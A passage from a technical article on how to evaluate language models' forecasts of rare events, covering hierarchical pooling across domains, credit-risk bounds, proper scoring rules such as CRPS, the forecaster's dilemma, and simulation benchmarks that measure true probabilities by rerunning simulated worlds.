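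The spread between clusters needs a wider prior. Around a forecast of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 within clusters corresponds to a spread of about 1.5, which a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 would practically rule out. A large spread also changes what the intercept means. With a spread of 1.5 and an intercept of zero, events forecast at 1% have a 1% probability in a typical cluster, but happen 2.6% of the time on average because a few clusters have much higher rates. The evaluator should therefore calculate the calibration ratio from the average over clusters.

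Because all 400 forecasts in the example are 1%, the estimate of the slope would simply repeat the prior.

Adding more language models does not add more events. If five models answer the same 400 questions, the data have 2,000 rows but still only nine events. Software that treats the rows as independent counts each event five times. When estimating the error the models share, the evaluator can weight each row by one-fifth.

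Some forecasting systems already use simple versions of this correction. *AIA Forecaster* applies Platt scaling, which recalibrates with one intercept and one slope, to its combined forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds an offset for each ForecastBench source and penalises large offsets, which has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. In preliminary runs without market prices, this method raised Kimi K2.5's score by 1.80 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score, compared with 1.48 for ordinary Platt scaling. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear overall gain.

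One offset per source may also be too coarse. ACLED's questions about tenfold spikes almost never resolved yes, and its questions about any increase resolved yes 23% of the time, but both get the same offset. The system raises every submitted forecast below 2% to 2%, so later recalibration can't distinguish 0.01% from 1%.

### Checking the model by simulation

Before fitting the model, the evaluator can draw values from the priors and simulate outcomes for all 400 questions. Without the domain and cluster terms, the prior for the average intercept gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 27 expected events. This range is wide but believable. If the simulations often produced 200 wars or epidemics, the priors would need to be narrower.

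Next, the evaluator can choose a true error for each domain, simulate outcomes from those errors, and check whether the fitted model recovers them. At least one simulation should include three well-calibrated domains and a fourth whose forecasts are ten times too low. Repeating that simulation many times shows how often the 95% interval for the fourth domain's error contains the true factor of 10.

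Outcomes simulated from the fitted model should resemble the real ones. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), Le fitted a hierarchical model to calibration slopes from prediction markets. Of the 216 observed slopes, 215 fell within their 95% prediction intervals. That is more than the expected 205, which Le attributes to cautious error estimates. With only four domains, this check can reveal a grossly wrong model but little else.

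Software usually fits these models by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of samples from the distribution of plausible parameter values. Evaluators should run several chains from different starting points and check that they give similar results.

### A domain with no outcomes

Suppose the evaluator also asked about solar storms severe enough to damage power grids, and none of those questions has resolved. The other domains provide an average error and some idea of how much domains differ, but no information about solar storms in particular.

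In the gamma example, the estimate for the new domain is the prior. With a rate of 1, the average calibration ratio is 2.25 and the 95% range is 0.3 to 6.0, so a stated probability of 0.5% could mean a true probability of about 0.16% to 3%. With a rate of 4, which fitted the counts equally well, the 95% range is 1.0 to 3.9.

Adding domains would improve the estimate of the spread between domains much more than adding questions to the existing four. Even if the evaluator knew the error in each of the four domains exactly, the 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed spread, assuming normally distributed errors. The interval would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five domains and from 0.76 to 1.5 times with twenty.

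### Testing whether the domains are exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the outcomes, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger error in one domain than in another. The domains' errors can still differ. If the evaluator knows of a reason for a difference, such as prompts that include market prices for wars but not for epidemics, the hierarchical model should include it as a separate term.

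The most direct test of pooling is to leave out one domain and predict it from the rest. The three domains other than war had four events where the forecasts implied three, a ratio of 1.33. A gamma prior with that mean and a rate of 1 gives about a 5% chance of five or more wars. This is only weak evidence against pooling, because the evaluator chose the most extreme of the four domains. Passing the test would also have been only weak evidence for pooling.

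Le had far more data, with 58.7 million trades from the exchange Kalshi in the main analysis. Political prices were usually too close to 50%, with slopes of up to 1.83, while weather prices in the last hour were too extreme, with a slope of 0.69. Le predicted the slopes from the domain, the time left and the size of the trade. The predictions explained 71.5% of the variation when Le left out one combination of these at a time, but they still performed poorly when Le left out a whole domain, such as when predicting politics from sports and finance.

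The same data also give a reason to pool. Once Le accounted for trades on the same event, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as the naive ones, and roughly half the variation between slopes was noise. The hierarchical model reduced the estimated deviation for politics from 0.156 to 0.107. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, so the results do not cover the probabilities that matter most for rare events.

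Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a risk model to a new hospital. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, simulated validation studies with 30 hospitals and about 1,000 events in each. Even with that much data, their intervals for an unseen hospital were often too narrow, especially for risks far from the overall event rate of 30%. They advise against calling a model "well calibrated" based on the average curve, because the model may overestimate risk on average but underestimate it in a particular hospital.

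### When the catastrophe is unlike the pool

A catastrophe may not belong in the same pool as the resolved questions, for several reasons. It may have a different mechanism, as can happen at the top of a severity ladder. The model may forecast ordinary wars from recent news and casualty data but base its estimate for a nuclear war on a few published opinions. The stated probability may also be much lower than any in the pool. The intercept is defined at 1%, so an error of 0.2 in the slope has no effect there but changes a forecast of 0.01% by a factor of 2.5.

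One way to give the pool less weight is to divide the prior's shape and rate by the same number. Halving both keeps the average ratio at 2.25 but widens the range for an unseen domain from 0.3–6.0 to 0.1–7.9. But the wider range still centres on the pool's average, which may be wrong for the catastrophe.

It is better for the report to state the probability that the catastrophe does not belong to the pool. Suppose the evaluator puts this at 30% and, if the catastrophe doesn't belong, assumes a ratio centred on 1, with a 95% range from one-twentieth to 20. The pool alone gives a 0.08% chance that the model understates the risk at least tenfold. Including the 30% probability raises that chance to about 2%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the catastrophe is unlike the pool. With a probability of 10% instead, the chance would be about 0.7%. The conclusion about very large errors therefore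 depends mostly on the evaluator's judgement about similarity.

### What pooling gains and what it can hide

The strongest argument for partial pooling is that it reduces error when each domain has little data. Suppose the true ratios follow the gamma prior and the forecasts in each domain add up to one expected event. Estimating each domain's ratio by its own observed ratio gives an expected squared error of 2.25, and so does using the prior mean for every domain. Partial pooling halves the error to 1.125.

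Barreñada and colleagues found a similar benefit in realistic data. They generated synthetic patients from the records of ten hospitals and estimated a calibration curve for each hospital. When each hospital had fewer than 500 events, partial pooling matched or beat separate curves, including in tests with only 20 events each. With more events, separate curves were sometimes better.

The strongest argument against pooling is that it reduces the average error across domains but can increase the error in an unusual domain, which may be the one the evaluator cares about most. Suppose the model understates the risk in one domain tenfold, and its forecasts there imply one event. The domain's own ratio of observed to implied events is very noisy but correct on average, with an expected squared error of 10. The pooled estimate averages only 6.1, and its expected squared error is 17.5. If that domain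 is pandemics and the others are minor accidents, the lower average error doesn't make up for the worse estimate of pandemic risk.

An evaluator should therefore publish each domain's raw counts beside the pooled estimates. The pooled estimates are better for correcting forecasts across many domains, as long as no domain is known to differ from the rest. But a high raw count in a dangerous domain deserves investigation even if the domain's pooled estimate looks ordinary.

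### Borrowing from a ranking of risks

Banks face a similar problem with loans to governments and large companies, which rarely default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) assumes only that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly by risk. In its example, grade A is the safest and grade C the riskiest, and nobody defaults.

If grade A is no riskier than B or C, the highest default rate it could have is one that all three grades share, so A's upper bound uses all 800 borrowers. B's bound uses the 700 borrowers in B and C, and C's bound uses only its own 300.

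| Grade | Borrowers | 95% upper bound from the grade alone | 95% upper bound using the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.95% | 0.37% |
| B | 400 | 0.75% | 0.43% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

This could help an evaluator who suspects that a model overstates small risks. A hundred questions forecast at 1% can't confirm this on their own, but if they are the safest of 800 questions and none of the 800 events happens, the upper bound of 0.37% contradicts the forecasts. The groups must contain different cases, so this method doesn't help with the rungs of a severity ladder, which all cover the same country-months.

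The method depends on a correct ranking. Basing the ranking on the model's own forecasts assumes that they separate more likely events from less likely ones, which the evaluator may still need to test. Correlation can also raise the bounds substantially. When Pluto and Tasche assumed that a shared economic factor linked the defaults, the bound for B rose from 0.43% to 1.45% and the bound for C from 0.99% to 2.78%. Defaults in one grade raise the bounds for safer grades too. With two defaults in B and one in C, the bound for A becomes 0.97%.

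Critics have called the resulting estimates too conservative. The estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of confidence level, which Tasche (2011) addresses in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the upper bound is 0.17% at 50% confidence and 0.47% at 95%. Tasche proves that, if defaults are independent, these are also Bayesian upper bounds under a prior that slightly favours high default rates. A Bayesian average needs no confidence level and is 0.20% here if the prior treats all rates as equally likely. Tasche also notes that the original method can give nearly identical estimates for different grades, as it does for A and B in the table.

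### Borrowing from human forecasts

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) borrows information from people to correct a model's forecasts. Its Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over the event's probability, made up of several beta distributions. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures how uncertain the correction is.

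The calibrator can't learn that uncertainty from outcomes alone. A wide and a narrow beta distribution, each with a mean of 60%, give a single yes-or-no event the same 60% chance, so every outcome fits them equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. They use the spread between forecasters for Metaculus questions, but for Polymarket questions they use the movement of the price over time, which measures something different.

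They collected 11,355 resolved questions and tested the calibrator on the latest 1,614. It improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. On 3,208 questions from a new platform, Kalshi, Platt scaling raised the expected calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A correction that helps on one set of questions can therefore do harm on another. The calibrator avoided this by taking each question's wording into account.

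The method as tested suits rare events poorly. The Metaculus forecasts come in 100 bins, so 0.01% and 0.9% both fall in the lowest bin. Dai and colleagues also deliberately prevent extreme predictions by requiring both parameters of each beta distribution to exceed 1. A distribution with a mean of 0.1% therefore needs a second parameter above 999, whereas their example of a wide distribution around 60% has parameters of 3 and 2.

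If people share a mistaken belief about pandemics, their agreement will lead the calibrator to assign high confidence to the same mistake. Matching human opinion does not demonstrate calibration on events without resolved outcomes. An evaluator testing a model's own estimate should score it before any such correction.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers have mostly used hierarchical models to estimate how often AI systems succeed at tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain accuracies, with a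 wide interval.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but their example prior would be a bad choice for rare events. It gives the spread between domains a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. At the prior's median spread, 95% of domains have odds within about 14% of the typical domain's odds, which is close to treating all domains as the same. The coding and reasoning results differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, and thousands of answers easily overcame the prior, but nine events would not.

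A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. On tasks for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability is useful, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

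*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is more cautious about the Bayesian approach. It keeps to frequentist methods for its small-sample evaluation software, although it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It considers the lack of any uncertainty estimate a much greater risk than the choice between the two schools. Future Ethics quotes a report by NIST, the US standards institute, that calls generalized linear mixed models "one promising approach" to AI evaluation. The recalibration model above is one of these. The report also warns against confusing performance on a benchmark's own questions with performance in general. The same distinction applies between the four observed domains and an unseen one.

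*HiBayES* (Luettgau et al.) treats two systems as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other, a rule that can mislead when data are scarce. Applied to domains, it would declare the model's calibration equivalent for epidemics, with an interval of 0.6 to 4.6, and solar storms, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.0. But the interval for solar storms is wide only because none of those questions has resolved. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

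## Scoring the tail of a full distribution

If an evaluator asks whether conflict will kill at least 10,000 people in a country next month, the answer is no whether 9,000 people die or nobody does. Asking how many people will die keeps that difference. If the model answers with a full distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death toll, the evaluator can test the forecast against every month's outcome, including months with few or no deaths.

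### Quantiles and pinball loss

A quantile forecast gives values that the outcome should fall below with given probabilities. For example, a model might put the 10th percentile of next month's deaths at 20, the median at 150 and the 90th percentile at 900. If the model's forecasts are calibrated, about 90% of outcomes fall below the 90th percentiles it gave for them.

None of the 600 country-months in the earlier severity ladder had 10,000 deaths, but about 60 should exceed the forecast 90th percentile if the forecasts are calibrated. That is enough to detect a twofold error, even after allowing for wars that last for months. The check is weaker further into the tail, because only about six months should exceed the 99th percentile and 0.6 the 99.9th.

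Pinball loss scores one quantile. If *τ* is its level (0.9 for the 90th percentile), *q* the stated value and *y* the outcome,

pinball loss = *τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

With a 90th percentile of 900, a month with 100 deaths gives a loss of 0.1 × 800 = 80, and a month with 1,700 deaths gives a loss of 0.9 × 800 = 720. Raising *q* by one death adds 0.1 to the loss when the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 when it is higher. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, so reporting the forecaster's actual 90th percentile minimizes the expected loss.

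### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It asks "will the outcome exceed *z*?" for every possible threshold *z* and adds up the Brier scores. If *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most *z*,

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity, here deaths.

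Suppose models A and B both give a 70% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of 100. A puts the remaining 10% on 1,000 deaths, and B puts it on 10,000. If nobody dies, A's score is 100 × 0.3² + 900 × 0.1² = 18.

| Deaths | CRPS of A | CRPS of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 108 |
| 100 | 58 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 778 | 868 |
| 10,000 | 9,778 | 8,068 |

Both models give a 10% chance of at least 1,000 deaths, so their Brier scores at that threshold are always equal, but their CRPS values differ every month. If A's distribution is correct, the expected CRPS is 102 for A and 192 for B. If B's is correct, it is 1,002 for A and 912 for B, so B has the better (lower) average even though A scores better in nine months out of ten.

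Forecasting a distribution *F* instead of the true distribution *G* raises the expected score by ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)]² d*z*. As with the Brier score, errors in small probabilities add little. Suppose the true chance of exceeding each threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths is 1% and a model assigns 0.1%. This tenfold error adds 0.009² × 90,000, or about 7, to the expected score. Assigning 30% when the true chance is 40%, for each threshold below 1,000 deaths, adds 10.

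### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that anyone judged only after disasters does best by always predicting one. An evaluator who scores only the months in which a disaster happened creates this incentive. Public judgement often works the same way. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

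Selecting cases by outcome makes a proper score improper. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of breaking out, and the evaluator scores the forecast only if it does. The Brier score is then (1 − *p*)², which is best at *p* = 100%. Similarly, if the evaluator scores a full distribution only when the outcome is above some threshold, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their distribution conditional on the outcome being above it.

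Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from normal distributions whose mean changed from case to case. Their perfect forecaster used the true mean for each case, the unconditional forecaster used only the overall distribution, and the extremist added 2.5 to each true mean.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
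| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then anticipate the extreme cases.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about 10% of the total, all four statistical models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter. An evaluator can safely select cases by forecast rather than by outcome, for example every month in which the model's 90th percentile exceeded 1,000 deaths.

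### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The last column of the table shows the remedy. A threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold a weight *w*(*z*) and still scores every case:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*.

Setting the weight to 1 above 5,000 deaths and 0 below makes the score depend only on the model's forecast for tolls above 5,000. A month with a lower toll still affects the score, because a model that gave a high probability to a toll above 5,000 loses points. The score remains proper, and the extremist again ranks last in the simulation.

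The weighted CRPS adds no information about events that haven't happened. With a threshold of 5,000, model A above gets a perfect score of 0 in every month with fewer deaths, while B gets 50. If no month reaches the threshold, the model with the thinner tail always scores better. Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted CRPS increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too thin. Overall, the weighted scores were no more reliable than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast.

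Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove a more basic limit. For any choice of weights, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

The ordinary CRPS can also give the same expected score to forecasts that err in opposite directions. According to a formula from Taillardat and colleagues, if the true 99.9th percentile is about 10, a forecaster who puts it at 30 and one who puts it at 2.3 can both have an expected CRPS of about 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. Counting the outcomes below each forecaster's median would distinguish the two, since 75% would fall below the first forecaster's median and 19% below the second's. That check would not detect a forecaster whose distribution was wrong only in the far tail.

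Taillardat and colleagues propose studying how scores are distributed when outcomes are extreme. Their index favoured rainfall forecasts with specially modelled tails, but it requires forecasts that are already calibrated. In a simulation with a million scores per forecaster, it ranked a miscalibrated extremist above the ideal forecaster, so it can't show whether a language model is calibrated.

### A test in a simulated world

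The choice between a Brier score and the CRPS can reverse a conclusion about language models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, found that more capable models made better yes-or-no forecasts but worse long-range distributions.

The main test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The program stops each game at turn 60 and produces a report of about 300 lines on every civilisation's money, territory, cities and technology. The model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one question, the model forecasts how many cities the Komi civilisation, which has about 19, will have at turn 240. In a matching question, it forecasts whether Komi will have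 more than 25. Models made almost no mistakes when asked about facts in the report, so poor reading doesn't explain their forecasting errors.

For the numerical questions, models gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by CRPS and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the correlations below, a positive value means more capable models scored better.

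| Test | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Game, CRPS, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Game, CRPS, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Game, Brier score on yes-or-no questions | +0.45 |

The −0.42 estimate has a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02. That interval accounts only for the choice of 28 models, because Merrill and colleagues held the questions fixed. Lee and colleagues list 2,310 numerical questions from 11 games, so a different set of games could change the result by more than the interval suggests.

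The reversal also appears when both scores come from the same forecasts, so it isn't caused by asking two kinds of question. Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. On the four quantities that often fall during a game (money, territory, population and cities), the Brier score of these probabilities had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the percentile forecasts had a correlation of −0.51. For technology and overall score, which seldom fall for long, more capable models tended to have better CRPS even 210 turns ahead.

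### Epidemics and a linear control

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. The models saw 60 days of daily infections as a list of unlabelled numbers, and infections grew roughly exponentially over that period. Some time after those 60 days, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%, and cases fell. The correlation between capability and CRPS was −0.62. It was +0.61 in a control with linear growth before the same kind of sudden drop, and +0.70 when the drop was made permanent.

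A drop alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The effect seems to require accelerating growth that later reverses, although the study has no series in which accelerating growth continues. Growth reversed in every simulated epidemic before the longest forecast date, so the reversal was certain rather than rare.

The measles data are a fairer test because Merrill and colleagues did not select them for severity. They used 1,339 state-seasons, each covering one US state's epidemic season between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. Models saw 12 weeks of case counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.42 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20. The result depends somewhat on which models are included. Without the three Mistral models, the 16-week correlation weakened to −0.20.

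They also compared four versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 simulated epidemics: the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. At the longest range, assistant training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, but in none of the linear series for either model.

### Where the 90th percentile went wrong

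Most of the change came from the upper tail. In the game, the correlation between capability and pinball loss at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest range to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation at the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates accordingly, which left those estimates far too high when the growth ended.

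Yet the more capable models were better calibrated at the 90th percentile, with correlations of +0.53 at the longest range in the game and +0.54 in the 16-week measles forecasts. Averaged over the models, only 61% of outcomes in the former and 21% in the latter fell below the stated value, rather than 90%. Calibration measures how often outcomes exceed that value, but pinball loss also depends on how far they are from it. If a model states a 90th percentile of a million and 100 cases occur, the loss is about 100,000, which can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

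Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to overshooting in routine seasons. But if 79% of measles outcomes exceeded the stated 90th percentile, most of those forecasts were too low. Three of the more capable models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were far too high and raised the averages. An evaluator needs to report calibration to show the frequent underestimates and CRPS to show the enormous overshoots.

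Lee and colleagues also report poor calibration in the lower tail. At the longest ranges, about half of the outcomes for a civilisation's money fell below the stated 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have.

### Telling the models what the numbers are

A person who knew the numbers were measles cases would expect them to fall, so Merrill and colleagues added a sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease. The correlation moved from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks.

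Results in other domains were mixed. For covid-19 infections in 60 countries, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. This may partly reflect memory, since the models could have seen those case counts in training. For US house prices before the 2008 crash, naming the city removed the effect. Identifying details made no difference for 12 episodes of hyperinflation, although models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

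Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent US data and +0.22 for epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differed clearly from zero. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to influenza growing less explosively than measles. The results fit that explanation, but the historical test had only seven models and could easily have missed an effect.

### How far the result carries

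The study covers 29 models but not the current leaders; the most capable model it includes is Claude Opus 4.6. In the epidemic and economic tests, most models ran with minimal reasoning or none. The limited reasoning probably doesn't explain the result, because the correlation in the game was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default, and extra reasoning barely changed the long-range measles forecasts of three other models. Merrill and colleagues chose the covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, so those tests show that the failure can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

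Results for newer models are mixed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a November paper on the simulated games, reports that no model's numerical forecasts beat a simple baseline that predicts the typical change seen in other games. It also scores mid-range and tail probabilities separately. Among eight leading models at turn 210, GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst tail score despite having one of the better mid-range scores, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the best tail score and the worst mid-range score. The rank correlation between capability and tail score was zero, but eight models are too few to confirm the earlier pattern or rule it out.

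Results on real-world numerical questions show the opposite. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but none was calibrated. Intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the outcome 79.1% of the time, and most models' intervals contained fewer than 65% of outcomes above 100,000.

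Few of these questions involve explosive growth. Qin and Andriushchenko also score the logarithms of the values rather than the values themselves, so a forecast ten times too high gets the same penalty whether the quantity is small or large. An evaluator of death tolls could do this too, after adding one to each toll because zero has no logarithm. Reporting the CRPS on both the original and logarithmic scales would show whether a few enormous overshoots decided the ranking.

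### Beyond the largest observation

None of these scores tests a model's forecasts for outcomes larger than any in the data. In the game and epidemic tests, the highest percentile was the 90th, so "tail" meant the worst tenth of outcomes. An evaluator could ask a model for the 99.99th percentile, but hundreds of outcomes would be too few to check the answer.

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For many distributions, the amount *x* by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

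P(excess > *x*) = (1 + *γx*/*σ*)^(−1/*γ*).

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape *γ* sets how slowly excesses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths in a month and the scale is also 1,000. The table gives the chance that a month above the threshold reaches each of two higher tolls.

| Shape | More than 10,000 deaths | More than 100,000 deaths |
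|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 240 |

With 100 independent months above the threshold, an estimated shape of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. The data would therefore be compatible with every row, even though the rows' estimates for 100,000 deaths differ by a factor of about 16,000. The ladder had only three months above 1,000 deaths.

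The extrapolation also assumes that the threshold is high enough for the formula to hold and, as on the severity ladder, that the same process produces the smaller and larger events. Lowering the threshold brings in more data but makes the formula less likely to hold. If a model's probability of 100,000 deaths matches the fitted curve, that probability is consistent with both assumptions, but no outcome has tested either of them.

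## Testing against events whose true probability is known

A computer can run a simulated war thousands of times and count how often it kills 100,000 people, which nobody can do with a real war. The share of runs in which an event happens estimates its true probability in the simulation, so an evaluator can grade a single forecast without waiting for an outcome. If a model forecasts 5% and the event happens in 12 of 1,000 runs, the forecast was about four times too high. The exact 95% interval for the true probability is 0.6% to 2.1%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

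### Restarting a simulation

The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* works this way. As in the game tests described earlier, the model forecasts from a report on a simulated world. A program saves the world's complete state, restores it 1,000 times with different random numbers, and counts how often each event happens. The June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* used a single hidden continuation, so each question had only one outcome, as in the real world.

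If an event has probability *p*, the standard error of its measured rate over *n* runs, as a fraction of *p*, is √[(1 − *p*)/(*np*)]. For rare events, this is about one divided by the square root of the number of events seen. The table shows how many runs a 95% interval of a given relative width requires.

| Precision | Events needed | Runs if *p* is 1% | Runs if *p* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
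| ±20% | 96 | 9,500 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 380 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |

One of the benchmark's simulations is Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity, run here without a player. Simulating ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds, so 38,000 such runs would take about 70 minutes on one processor core and 3.8 million would take about five days.

More runs from one saved state measure the same probability more precisely, but they don't test the forecaster on anything new. To estimate a model's average error, ten runs from each of 100 cities are better than 1,000 runs from a single city.

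### Getting by with fewer runs

Adaptive splitting concentrates computing on simulation runs that are approaching the event. Suppose the event is a large epidemic with a probability of 0.01%. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, finds the size that only the largest tenth of the epidemics reach, and discards the other runs. The evaluator then copies the surviving runs, each as it was when it reached that size, to bring the total back to 1,000, and continues each copy with new random numbers. If a tenth of the runs survive each of four rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

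If the copies soon become independent, the relative standard error is √[4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)], or 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision, while this method needs at most 4,000. The method requires a score that shows which runs are getting closer to the event. An epidemic's size works as a score, but there may be no sign that a plane crash is coming.

Importance sampling changes the simulation so that the event is common, then corrects for the change. Each run in which the event happens counts as

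(probability of the run under the original rules) / (probability under the altered rules).

Suppose an accident requires three independent valves to fail, each with a probability of 1%, so its true probability is one in a million. If the evaluator raises each probability to 50%, the accident happens in one run out of eight on average. Giving each accident a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, brings the expected average back to one in a million. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% then takes 700 runs instead of 100 million. But if the accident can also happen in a way that the altered probabilities make rarer, the estimate will usually be too low until one of those rare runs occurs and receives a very large weight.

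### What the simulated cities showed

*ForecastBench-Sim* asked 24 models 940 questions about rare events in 15 Micropolis cities. The events had an average measured probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. On 300 rare-event questions from Freeciv, the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, compared with a measured probability of 2%.

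Some of this overestimation comes from how the questions were selected. The test kept only questions with a measured probability of at most 5%, and the models could not see that probability. Suppose half of all cities have a 1% risk, half have a 9% risk, and the reports don't show which is which. A forecaster who says 5% for every city is calibrated, but looks five times too high on the selected cities, which are the ones with a 1% risk. The selection affects a base rate taken from other cities in the same way, and 16 of the 24 models beat that base rate in Micropolis. Selecting questions by type or deadline, which the forecaster can see, avoids this problem.

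The test also leaves out its rarest events, excluding 826 questions whose event never happened in 1,000 runs. An event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being excluded, and if it is included, its measured probability averages 0.16%. The scoring treats forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the results can't show whether a model distinguishes a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event.

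The runs also start from the complete saved state, while the model sees only a report, so even a perfect reader of the report could miss the measured probability for one city. An evaluator can allow for this by grouping all the questions, including those with no events, by forecast probability and comparing each group's average forecast with its average measured probability.

### Rare outputs of a language model

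An evaluator can also rerun a language model to measure how often it produces a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small, exact version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and asked how often each model would choose a particular token next. The models always chose their top-ranked token, so all the randomness came from the input.

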